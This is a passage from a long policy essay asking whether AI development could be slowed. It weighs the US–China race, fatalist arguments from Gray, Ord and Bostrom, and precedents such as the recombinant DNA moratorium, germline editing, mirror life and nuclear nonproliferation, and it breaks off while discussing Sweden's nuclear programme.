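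Some specialists think even this overstates what China gains from copying. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that outputs from frontier models are a good way to start training a reasoning model, but denies that they are the main source of Chinese progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* says the copying campaigns exposed by Anthropic have had a very mixed impact. If these sceptics are right, an American slowdown would slow China less than ChinaTalk expects. Anthropic says its latest defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%. If that lasts, the next generation of Chinese models should show how much China's progress depends on copying.

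If the Institute for Progress is about right, giving up half their compute would eventually set American labs back one doubling, or about three months of their lead. Giving up three-quarters would set them back about six and a half months, nearly the whole lead. The true loss would probably be smaller, because a follower gains less from copying a leader who is only slightly ahead. ChinaTalk similarly concludes that limits on compute, or on the use of AI to automate AI research, would use up much of the American lead but probably not all of it.

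Delaying releases would sacrifice even less of the American lead. If American companies held each new model back for six more months of safety testing, Chinese companies would wait six more months for anything new to copy, and the real gap between them might stay the same or even widen. The delay would allow more time for testing, but it wouldn't slow the growth of capabilities inside the companies.

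Both of these measures are modest. ChinaTalk concludes from its result that the United States could regulate AI without waiting for an agreement with China, and this seems right for rules that delay development by a few months. Astral Codex Ten goes further, arguing that safety rules affect the race so little that even the direction of the effect is uncertain. But neither argument would justify the United States stopping alone for ten years. According to Astral Codex Ten, Chinese planners expect to need about a decade to catch up in chipmaking. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much for two or three years but is unsure what will happen after that.

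Automated research is a more serious worry. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that AI was speeding up AI research noticeably but not decisively, and expected this to change within a few years. If each generation of models greatly speeds up work on the next, a country that gave up this advantage might lose months of lead much faster than past trends suggest. Estimates based on compute's past effects can't rule this out.

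Overtaking a competitor is also harder than catching up. Zhang Yiming, who founded TikTok's parent company ByteDance, banned his AI researchers from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a Chinese report that he thought copying Claude would at best keep narrowing the gap and would make it hard to get ahead. He may have had another motive, since other reporting says he wanted to avoid angering the White House.

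### How belief in a race can start one

In Grace's game, whether a player should build depends on how likely she thinks her rival is to build. If the chance of catastrophe is 50%, she should build whenever she thinks it more than 20% likely that her rival will. If the chance of catastrophe is 60%, that threshold rises to 50%. So two players who would both prefer to abstain can end up racing because neither fully trusts the other.

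The Manhattan Project began partly from a fear of this kind. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter that the physicist Leo Szilard had helped write, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might develop an atomic bomb. The fear was sensible, since chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission only months before. But by 1942 the German authorities had decided against an all-out effort to build a bomb, and the Allies didn't learn how little Germany had achieved until late 1944. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left the project, but nearly all his colleagues stayed, and they tested their bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany had surrendered.

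OpenAI also began with a rival in mind. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that he doubted anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, someone other than Google should do it first. He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI. Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI made the email public. They helped found OpenAI that December, and it released ChatGPT seven years later.

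ChatGPT, in turn, may have led DeepSeek to become the Chinese competitor that Americans now worry about most. AI Under Heaven quotes an unnamed source who says that without ChatGPT, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars. The company had been looking for an ambitious project and had considered nuclear fusion and air taxis. One anonymous source is thin evidence for what a company would otherwise have done, but the claim fits the history of the investment boom. Altman reasoned as if the race already existed, and OpenAI then did much to create it.

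Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, criticised talk of an AI race in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He argued that there was little evidence of a Chinese national drive for superintelligence, and that American claims about one could help provoke it and weaken the case for regulation and cooperation. Kyle Chan similarly told a US congressional committee in April 2026 that China's national programmes aim to put AI to work in factories, hospitals, schools and government. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) argues that the idea of a race obscures how different the two countries' strategies are.

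The distinction between a race for AGI and a race for useful products is slightly too simple. DeepSeek's chief executive came to see AGI as a good bet, and Epoch AI sees signs in China's latest Five-Year Plan that the government may be coming to the same view. China is also interested in military uses, as Chan acknowledges. A country can end up in a race without intending to, and by late 2026 it was harder to argue that there was no race than it had been in early 2025.

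Even so, American policymakers often fear advantages that China doesn't have. Qian examines several of them. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power is of little use for training AI without advanced chips. China also isn't luring its researchers home in large numbers. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable with slowing down, nobody had a clear answer. If no lead is large enough, getting further ahead will not make anyone more willing to slow down.

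Grace points out that if only fear of China keeps the United States from accepting limits, China is in an excellent position to reduce the danger, because it could propose that both slow down and expect the Americans to agree. How far each side could rely on such an agreement depends on how dangerous both governments think AI is. If they put the danger in the middle zone of her game, each would want to keep its promise as long as it trusted the other to do the same. If they think AI is fairly safe, each would gain by cheating, and a promise would mean little unless the other side could check that it was kept.

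## The argument that humanity lacks the wisdom to stop

Two governments could have every reason to slow AI down together and still fail, because their leaders were foolish, short-sighted or distracted. Fatalists' third premise is that people will always fail in this way. Gray blames human nature, which he thinks will never improve. Other writers think power has grown faster than wisdom, which leaves open whether wisdom could catch up. Still others blame institutions, which may learn of a technology's harms too late to do much about them.

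### Gray on human nature

In the passages of *Straw Dogs* that Farnam Street quotes, Gray argues that scientific knowledge accumulates, but in ethics and politics one generation can lose what an earlier one gained. So technology keeps giving more power to people who are no better than their ancestors. Pogroms are as old as Christendom, he writes, but the Holocaust also needed railways, the telegraph and poison gas. He agrees that the fault is in ourselves and not in our tools, but he thinks the frailty of human nature is "insoluble".

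Gray bases this view on evolution. Prospect's *Human conditions* (2002), a review that covers *Straw Dogs*, quotes his claim that the human mind "serves evolutionary success, not truth". The review objects that a species can outgrow the limits of the animals it came from. Elsewhere it points out that people regarded slavery as natural for most of history and found it repugnant only in the past 200 years. It also argues that if human minds can't discover truths, Gray has no reason to trust the theory of evolution.

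Gray could answer that science works even though scientists are irrational, because they check one another's results. But this would undermine his larger argument, because if one institution can get reliable knowledge out of unreliable people, another might get cautious decisions out of reckless ones. He has a better answer on slavery, which is that societies can lose moral gains. That is a serious problem for a permanent ban, but a much smaller one for a ten-year pause.

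### Power that outgrows wisdom

The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994) that humans had become powerful without becoming equally wise. Ord (2020) develops the same idea in *The Precipice*, a book about existential risks, which are dangers that could permanently destroy humanity's potential. He thinks humanity's wisdom has grown "only falteringly, if at all", while its technology has given it the means to destroy itself.

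His first example is from the Cuban Missile Crisis. On 27 October 1962, an American warship dropped depth charges near a Soviet submarine, B-59, to force it to the surface. The submarine had lost radio contact, so its captain, Valentin Savitsky, couldn't tell whether war had begun. He ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and the political officer, who held the other half of the firing key, agreed. On any of the other three submarines in the group, their agreement would have been enough to fire it. But B-59 happened to carry the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, who refused and persuaded the captain to surface.

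Ord thinks humanity was lucky that day and can't rely on luck forever. But he explicitly denies that his book is pessimistic, and argues that people can deal with the dangers they cause. A gap between power and wisdom doesn't seem to support fatalism by itself. A society can narrow the gap by becoming wiser or by acquiring power more slowly, so the gap is a reason to slow down. Whether humanity is wise enough to do so is a separate question, and hard to test because nobody has a good measure of a civilisation's wisdom.

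Nick Bostrom was more pessimistic in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he compared humanity facing advanced AI to small children playing with a bomb. The sensible thing would be to put the bomb down and find an adult. But there are many children, each with a separate trigger, and he thought one of them was bound to press it. Arkhipov could prevent a launch because it needed everyone's consent, whereas any one of Bostrom's children could set off the bomb.

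### Too early or too late

The British scholar David Collingridge described a different obstacle in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, changing it is easy, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. A city could easily have kept cars out in 1900 but had little reason to. By 1960 it had good reason, but half its residents lived in suburbs they could leave only by car.

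Even sensible people with ordinary foresight would face Collingridge's dilemma. Collingridge himself recommended favouring technologies that people can easily correct when they turn out badly, which assumes that people have some choice over how technology develops.

Scientists can sometimes investigate a danger before it arrives. Bostrom recounts in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that in 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Los Alamos laboratory, ordered calculations, which showed that it would not. The first nuclear test, in 1945, confirmed this. In 1954, however, American scientists predicted that a bomb called Castle Bravo would release the energy of about 6 megatons of TNT, and 8 at most. It released 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute.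 Fallout poisoned nearby islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

The early half of the dilemma fits AI only loosely. *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2024) quotes Alan Turing's warning from the early 1950s that people should at some stage expect machines "to take control". Few technologies have had such an early warning of the worst they might do, but governments do not agree on whether it is right. The later half fits better, since each year more businesses and public services depend on AI and would lose money without it.

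### When one reckless person is enough

Bostrom has also asked what would happen if somebody invented a technology that destroys civilisation by default. His answer depends on what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition, a description of the present world with three features:

- *Limited policing.* States can't watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or a small group to commit a serious crime.
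- *Limited global governance.* Countries have no reliable way to solve problems together when their vital security interests are at stake.
- *Varied motives.* Many people and governments act largely from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

Nick Bostrom imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Suppose one person in a million would use such a bomb on a city. If *n* people can make one and decide independently, the chance that at least one of them attacks a city is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ. That is about 1% when 10,000 people have the ability, 63% when a million have it, and almost 100% when ten million do. So even a population that is extremely wise on average could lose its cities if enough people were able to make the bomb.

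Moral improvement would do little to reduce the risk from such technologies. Bostrom suggests that halving the number of would-be destroyers might cut it by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows, even to within a factor of ten, how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation, so half as many might still be enough. To stop them all, a state might have to monitor everyone. Bostrom describes a world in which people wear cameras and microphones around their necks, and estimates that the system would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of the world's income. He says little about the system's drawbacks, which he thinks readers already know.

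These problems are much smaller while a technology is expensive. Training a frontier model takes a huge data centre, so the people who could do it are executives and officials whom a government can identify, inspect and persuade. Few of them are likely to want the end of civilisation, though ambition and fear of rivals may make them reckless. If each of five companies independently had a 10% chance of breaking an agreed limit, there would be a 41% chance that at least one would break it. With fifty companies, the chance would be over 99%. A regulator could watch five companies closely without putting the public under constant surveillance.

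Bostrom notes that a dangerous technology may need special equipment for several years before it becomes easy to use, which would give people time to prepare. Fatalists may be right that nobody could stop everyone who wanted a cheap and deadly form of AI from getting it, but that is a reason to act while it is still expensive. Bostrom also leaves open whether any technology of this kind exists, and says that civilisation is not necessarily doomed even if one does.

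### Restraint without wisdom

People often avoid harmful things without being wise. Grace gives the example of eating sand, which nearly everyone avoids without treaties or inspectors because they know it is bad for them. If advanced AI would probably kill whoever built it, refusing to build it would take no more virtue than refusing to eat sand. The main task would be to spread good information.

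Social pressure can have the same effect with even less thought. Grace observes that even people who find Victorian clothes more beautiful than modern ones rarely wear them in the street, because it would look odd. If AI research came to seem disreputable, many researchers might leave the field without studying the arguments.

Societies also stop things they should have continued. According to Grace, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterial infection, from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. So a fatalist who thinks humanity is unwise should expect it to make mistakes in both directions, rather than to build everything it can.

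But someone who eats sand soon regrets it and harms only themselves, whereas an AI company may make money for years before anything goes wrong, and most of the harm would fall on other people. Bostrom considers an action that slightly raises the income of anyone who takes it but would ruin civilisation if half the world took it. He guesses that a gain of less than 1% could tempt that many people. Grace admits that good information won't restrain people who are irrational or have unusual values. It also won't restrain people who understand the danger but expect to profit before it arrives.

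### Who would have to stop

Gray says there is no "we" that could halt AI. He is right in the sense that humanity can't make decisions as a single agent. But a few companies, rather than humanity as a whole, decided to build AI. Stopping them would take decisions by boards, legislatures, courts and regulators, which already exist and regularly prohibit things.

Grace is irritated by careless talk of what "we" should do. She thinks people who use the word usually mean the United States or their own circle of AI safety researchers, and give up when that group has no good options instead of looking for someone else who does. She adds that countries needn't coordinate centrally, because governments have similar reasons to fear losing power to machines and might pass similar laws separately.

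This answers Gray's point about the missing "we", but the bodies able to act may not want to. A government that expects to gain wealth and military strength from AI may be the least willing to restrain the technology. When the problem is between governments, no existing body has authority over them all, which is the gap Bostrom's second feature describes.

Institutions can make up for some individual failings. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that people who share a pasture, a fishery or an irrigation system often manage to preserve it, even though each would gain by taking more. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule dating from 1517 barred villagers from sending more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. Villagers could follow the rule without understanding overgrazing, and their neighbours could check that they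 did by counting their cows.

Most of Ostrom's successes involved small communities whose members could watch one another and adjust their rules after a bad year. The companies at the frontier of AI are also few, so in that respect they are more like a village than the whole world. But Ostrom's villagers could recover from their mistakes and had generations of trial and error behind them. Ord points out that existential risks call for foresight because trial and error would allow no second chance.

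### What the public wants and what it believes

Aguirre wrote in 2024 that polls showed a strong majority against building machines smarter than people. He campaigns for a limit on AI, and people who tell a pollster that they oppose something may not accept higher prices or slower medical progress to prevent it. But if he is right about the polls, the failure to stop is a poor guide to humanity's wisdom, because it reflects the judgement of the small number of people who decide what to build.

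People can want AI slowed and still believe that nobody will manage it, so opposition to AI is not evidence of confidence that people can control it. Pollsters asking about control would also have to specify whether they meant control of the machines or of their development. For example, the philosopher Tamlyn Hunt argues in Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* that nobody will ever be able to control a superintelligence, and calls for a global pause in developing frontier models.

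### When experts disagree

All these replies are weaker when experts disagree about the danger. People avoid eating sand partly because no reputable nutritionist recommends it, but a chief executive can find a distinguished scientist to support almost any decision about AI. Grace reported in 2022 that the median machine-learning researcher in a survey put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 5–10%, with many putting it much lower and many much higher.

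Even experts who share a conclusion can disagree greatly about the odds. Hunt recounts a friendly argument with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist whose work he cites to argue that superintelligence is uncontrollable. Yampolskiy thought safety research might raise the chance of a controllable system from 1% to 2%, while Hunt thought it might go from one in a trillion to two in a trillion. Their starting points differ by a factor of ten billion. Neither figure is a measurement, and they would be little help to a minister deciding whether to fund the research.

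Bostrom imagines that the Manhattan Project's scientists had found a 1% chance that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and had needed ten more years to settle the question. He supposes that their leaders would have wanted to wait but might have gone ahead for fear of Hitler. People could also make a fatal mistake without such a rival. Bostrom describes a case in which everyone coordinates perfectly and agrees that a technology's benefits outweigh its risks, but is wrong. Neither self-interest nor good institutions acting on the best available advice would prevent this mistake.

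Experts can agree on a delay without agreeing on the size of the danger. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5%, and thinks an extra year of safety research would lower it to 4.9%, should expect that year to save about 8 million of the 8 billion people now alive. About 60 million people die each year. If she thinks AI would soon prevent more than 8 million of those deaths a year, she should expect the delay to lead to more deaths among people alive today than it prevents, though she might still want it for the sake of future generations. Her decision depends on how much she thinks AI would improve medicine and what researchers would achieve with another year, and experts disagree about those too.

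## When scientists halted their own work on genes

In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked their whole field to delay certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. They asked for the delay even though they did not know how dangerous the experiments were. Since then biologists have held back from cloning people, from editing the genes of future children and, most recently, from building bacteria out of mirror-image molecules. Campaigners often cite such cases as precedents, as in the 2023 open letter asking for an AI pause.

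Work can stop because scientists disapprove of it, funders refuse to pay, a law forbids it, or hardly anyone wants the result. The first three are ways for people to control a technology. Low demand is unlikely to stop work on AI, which a great many people want.

### The recombinant DNA pause

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from the monkey virus SV40 into the bacterium *E. coli*. The virus can cause tumours in rodents, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut, though Berg's laboratory strain did not. Colleagues feared that altered bacteria might escape and give laboratory workers cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment.

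Others soon found easier ways to join DNA, and the president of the US National Academy of Sciences asked Berg for advice. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg met seven scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974, and their open letter appeared in *Science* on 26 July. Its signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the most practical version of the technique and so had the most to gain from using it.

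They asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not have in nature. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. The signatories also called for an international meeting early the next year to decide what to do. They admitted that they were judging potential rather than demonstrated risks, and that the delay would postpone, and perhaps end, some worthwhile research.

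Many scientists protested the moratorium, but the National Library of Medicine, which calls it the first voluntary one in the history of science, says it was "universally observed". Nobody could have checked every laboratory in the world, so this probably means that no breach became known.

The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, with about 150 scientists and a few lawyers. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reported that the participants agreed most of the work should resume, with precautions that matched the estimated risk of each experiment. The safest experiments would need only ordinary good laboratory practice, while the most dangerous would need airlocks, protective clothing and air pressure low enough to keep microbes from drifting out. The scientists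 also wanted to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, as a biological barrier. They thought the rules should be strictest at the beginning and change as knowledge improved. They considered a few experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes, too risky for any laboratory of the time.

In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned this scheme into detailed guidelines. Scientists who broke them could lose their grants, but the guidelines did not bind private companies. NIH relaxed them substantially in 1978 and again over the next few years, as none of the feared harms appeared. By then Boyer's company, Genentech, had used altered bacteria to make human insulin.

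### Why the pause held

The moratorium began as a norm without legal force, but several circumstances made it easy to keep. Few laboratories had the skills and materials for the work, and their leaders knew one another. Many relied on the same public funders, so a scientist who ignored the letter risked alienating the people who would judge their next grant application. The pause lasted only about seven months, and scientists knew from the start that a meeting would review it.

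It also stopped the leading laboratories at the same time. Biologists compete fiercely to publish first, but a researcher loses little by waiting if her rivals wait too. This is the middle zone of Grace's game, where each player does best to copy the other. The fatalist's second premise, that competition forces everyone to keep going, did not hold for these biologists for seven months.

Competition became harder to resist once the technique could make money. In early 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to copy the gene for rat insulin, used a piece of carrier DNA that NIH had not yet certified. They later destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier. This minor breach happened under formal guidelines, whereas there is no known breach of the informal moratorium. AI companies are under far more commercial pressure than any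 biologist was in 1974.

The reference article *Asilomar Conference* describes the meeting's broader implications as controversial. Critics such as the historian Susan Wright object that the organisers limited the agenda to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the deliberate alteration of human genes, and that most of the people who decided on the rules wanted to use the technique. Some critics also suspect that the scientists regulated themselves to keep legislators from doing it. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, made the opposite complaint. He had signed the letter but came to think that the rules wasted years on imaginary dangers.

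Both complaints have some merit. Nobody at Asilomar was seriously deciding whether recombinant DNA should exist, so the case can't show that scientists can give up a technology for good. The scientists influenced when certain experiments took place and with what safeguards, which are two of the five things that people might influence about AI. Watson may have been right that the danger was small, but nobody knew that in 1974, and seven months was a short time to wait to find out more.

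### Editing the genes of future children

Altering the genes of a sperm, an egg or an early embryo changes every cell of the resulting person, who can pass the change on to descendants. Many governments rejected this well before anyone could do it reliably. *Human Germline Interventions* (Hildt, 2016) cites the Council of Europe's 1997 convention on biomedicine, which rules out any intervention that aims to change the genes of a person's descendants.

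From 2012 a tool called CRISPR made editing DNA much cheaper and more precise. In October 2015 the bioethics committee of UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, opposed heritable changes, arguing that they would endanger the equal dignity of human beings and revive eugenics, as UN News (2015) reported. Two months later scientists at an international summit in Washington concluded that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had settled the safety questions and society had reached broad agreement.

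He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist, edited embryos anyway, and in November 2018, just before a second summit in Hong Kong, he announced that twin girls had been born from them. Their father had HIV, and He Jiankui had tried to make the girls resistant to the virus by disabling a gene called CCR5. Scientists in China and abroad condemned him, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. A third edited child, from another couple, had been born by then.

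He's experiment is evidence for the fatalist's view that one reckless person can defeat a norm, but others did not rush to follow him. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* describes how Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, two of the scientists who had developed CRISPR, joined a call in *Nature* for a moratorium on heritable editing. China had relied on guidelines, which *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* calls less enforceable than laws. In 2021, China made implanting an edited embryo a crime. Eight years after He's announcement, nobody has publicly shown that another gene-edited child exists.

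Laws against the practice are common. *Recent Developments in the Regulation of Heritable Human Genome Editing* recounts a 2020 survey of 106 countries by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues, which found that 96 had relevant policies. Of those, 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with possible exceptions, and none expressly permitted it. The count includes guidelines and treaties as well as statutes, so it overstates how many countries could imprison someone like He. Eleven countries expressly allowed editing embryos in the laboratory without implanting them, and 23 prohibited it.

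In the United States, Congress forbids the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to spend money considering trials that involve edited embryos. Because nobody may run such a trial without the FDA's permission, the budget restriction works as a ban. But Congress has to renew it each year, so opponents of the ban need only persuade legislators to leave it out of a spending bill.

### Companies that want to try again

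Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* reports that three startups, Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, were considering pregnancies with gene-edited embryos in 2025. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out, and one of them, Cathy Tie, started another company, Origin Genomics.

NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) reports that Tie's scientists at Origin's laboratory in New York take stem cells from donated embryos with serious genetic disorders and test which editing tools correct the fault. Tie hopes to gather enough safety data to convince Congress to lift the ban. Preventive has raised $30 million from investors including Sam Altman, according to Bibaleze.si's *Otroci po naročilu*, a Slovenian article that relays British and American reporting. The company has reportedly considered working in the United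 Arab Emirates, where the rules are looser. Its founder says it has no current plans to implant embryos and will publish its results before considering trials.

NPR reports that most scientists still think it is too early to try to create a gene-edited baby, and that some think it may never be safe. The biologist Robin Lovell-Badge worries that Origin will make a mistake that sets the field back. R. Alta Charo, a specialist in law and bioethics, fears that patients will travel to unregulated clinics abroad. Fyodor Urnov, who studies gene editing at Berkeley, doubts that the companies' real interest is disease and thinks they want to produce improved babies. Tie denies this.

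Whether the norm has held depends partly on what it was. UNESCO's committee objected to heritable changes as such, however safe the tools, while most scientists objected to editing with unsafe tools. A 2018 review of ethics statements, *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?*, found that most opposed heritable editing "at the current time". Days after He's announcement, the organisers of the Hong Kong summit wrote that it was time to define a responsible path towards clinical trials.

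The norm has therefore held so far, but the scientists designed it to delay the practice until it was safe. A company that promises to prove safety first is trying to meet that condition. Meanwhile, laboratories have developed newer methods, such as base editing and prime editing, that make fewer mistakes. Forbidding a use while research continues gives people time to make the technology safer, but it also makes the prohibition harder to defend each year. The same would be true of a rule that kept AI companies from releasing stronger models but let them keep training such models.

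### Human cloning

Startups have not rushed into human cloning. In February 1997, scientists in Scotland announced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Later that year, UNESCO's member states declared that nobody should clone human beings, and many countries passed laws against it. No US federal statute forbids it, though the FDA claims authority over any attempt and several states ban it. Nearly thirty years after Dolly, there is no confirmed case of a cloned person.

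Safety is one reason. Chinese scientists who cloned monkeys in 2018 placed 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers to get two healthy births. A doctor who tried this with women would cause many failed pregnancies and probably end up in court. But unsafe tools and the threat of prison did not stop investors from backing embryo editing, so low demand for cloning probably explains part of the difference. A clone cures no disease, and infertile couples have other ways to have children. Barnett and colleagues similarly object that cloning offers nobody a quick advantage.

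Embryo editing has more customers, though fewer than its promoters suggest, because screening is a close substitute. Doctors can test a couple's embryos and implant a healthy one. A parent with one faulty copy of a gene passes it to half of their embryos on average, so a couple with five embryos has a 97% chance of at least one without it. The strongest demand for editing comes from people for whom screening has failed, such as Nicole and Asaf Ezra, who were interviewed by NPR and have invested in Origin and donated three embryos to it. Nicole has an inherited condition that causes growths in the bowel, which can become cancerous, and surgeons removed most of her large intestine when she was 13. After several rounds of treatment, the couple had only one healthy embryo, and that pregnancy ended in a miscarriage.

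### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life almost always uses only one, building its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA with right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. Nobody can make one yet, and *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports expert estimates that it would take another 10 to 30 years.

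In December 2024 a group of scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should try to create mirror bacteria. Zimmer (2024) reported in the *New York Times* that they had also published a 299-page technical report and wanted a ban on research that could lead to such an organism. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might all be unable to fight a mirror infection. Most antibiotics would probably fail, as would the viruses that normally keep bacteria in check. A mirror bacterium would find less usable food, and some scientists' fears about its spread are extrapolations that nobody can confirm without building one, but building one on the mistaken assumption that it was safe could do irreversible harm.

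Some of the people who gave the warning had wanted to build mirror cells themselves. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, gave up her project after studying the risks, according to The Express Tribune's *'Mirror bacteria' synthesis could pose threat to humanity, experts warn*. The European Union, the United States and China had all funded work on mirror life, some of it as late as 2019. In February 2025, scientists returned to Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the first meeting, and nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows it is safe. Members of the group that organised the statement wrote for Think Global Health that, to their knowledge, all research aimed at mirror bacteria had stopped.

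Official bodies followed. According to United Nations University, the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers called the risks "extraordinarily high" in March 2026 and proposed a global forum to agree on red lines. UNESCO's bioethics committee has asked for a worldwide moratorium. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms. Scientists who fail to recognise and report forbidden research can lose federal funding for up to five years.

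These steps amount to a norm and a funding rule. *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a Straits Times article by scientists who co-hosted a meeting on the subject in Singapore in September 2026, notes that there is no binding global ban and that many of the restrictions do not apply to privately funded research. The U.S. government acknowledges that stopping all such research by American organisations would require new legislation.

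The restraint has also required little sacrifice. NTI's *Risky Business* argues that a mirror organism would have no practical benefit, and slides on the National Academies website quote a report that nobody at the 2025 Asilomar meeting claimed the benefits would outweigh the risks. Scientists gave up a fascinating project, but no company lost a product. If AI researchers agreed as widely that superintelligence would be useless as well as dangerous, stopping it would be much easier.

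Even so, mirror life is a useful answer to Collingridge's dilemma. These scientists identified a danger at least a decade before anyone could cause it, and the people best placed to create mirror life stopped working on it. If they and their successors continue to hold back while the rest of biology advances, mirror life could become a counterexample to Bostrom's completion conjecture, but two years is far too short to tell.

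The harder decisions concern the steps towards a mirror cell. Mirror molecules are useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. One of them, etelcalcetide, treats dialysis patients with overactive parathyroid glands. Cells make proteins with a molecular machine called a ribosome, and a mirror ribosome could make mirror proteins far more easily than chemists can now. It would also be a large step towards a mirror cell, and the WHO (2026) notes that some scientists regard it as a red line. Others would draw the line closer to a living organism. Researchers at Minnesota announced in 2026 that they had assembled a synthetic cell from ordinary (not mirror) non-living chemicals, and that it could copy its genome and divide for a few generations. A company that wanted cheaper drugs could have a good commercial reason to build a mirror ribosome, and the American funding ban would not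 stop it from using its own money.

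## States that gave up nuclear and biological weapons

Biologists gave up mirror life before anyone had found a use for it, but nuclear weapons had an obvious use from the beginning. A country without them had no other weapon that could match a rival's bomb. If competition forces everyone to adopt a decisive technology, most countries that could build the bomb would have built it.

Many people expected far more states to build nuclear weapons than have done so. Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, said he was "haunted by the feeling" that the world might have ten nuclear powers by 1970, instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He thought an American president in the 1970s might have to deal with as many as 25. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, counts nine: the United States, Russia,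 Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel.

Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, so he had a reason to stress the worst case. Knox and Squassoni (2021) describe a less alarming Defense Department memo from earlier in 1963, which predicted eight new nuclear powers, for a total of 12. The memo listed cost, lack of military need and international disapproval as factors that might deter other countries. Even that forecast was too high. After India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, the Central Intelligence Agency judged that ten more countries had the potential and the incentives to follow, according to the history website Bunk. Only Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa did.

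### How many countries tried

*When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) found that 31 countries had at least explored a nuclear weapons programme since the late 1930s, and that ten acquired weapons they could deliver. Published summaries of the paper disagree on whether 16 or 17 countries went beyond exploring and launched a programme.

About two-thirds of the countries that considered building nuclear weapons never got them, but around six in ten of those that launched a programme succeeded, a figure that better supports fatalism. Many of the countries that stopped did so early, when governments had spent little and few officials' careers depended on the project. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), by the researcher Matthijs Maas, similarly reports that countries abandoned most of the 31 to 38 programmes they had "undertaken or considered", a phrase that covers anything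 from a feasibility study to a finished bomb. Neither count includes rich, technically advanced countries that never seriously considered building one.

### Sweden

Sweden came close to building nuclear weapons before it stopped. It was neutral and lay across the Baltic from the Soviet Union, and its scientists began studying the bomb in 1945. Jonter (2010), in *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968*, concludes that by 1968 the country could have produced nuclear weapons within a few years.

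Sweden planned to use plutonium for its bombs, which forms inside a reactor as uranium fuel burns. It had its own uranium, a plant at Ranstad to extract it, and reactors designed to run on it without imported fuel. It lacked a reprocessing plant, where workers dissolve used fuel and separate out the plutonium. Arms Control Wonk (2009), a specialist blog, says most of the other nuclear facilities were in place by 1969. Sweden's Lansen jet could in theory have carried small nuclear weapons to Soviet-controlled ports, according to Wennstrom in the *Spectator*.

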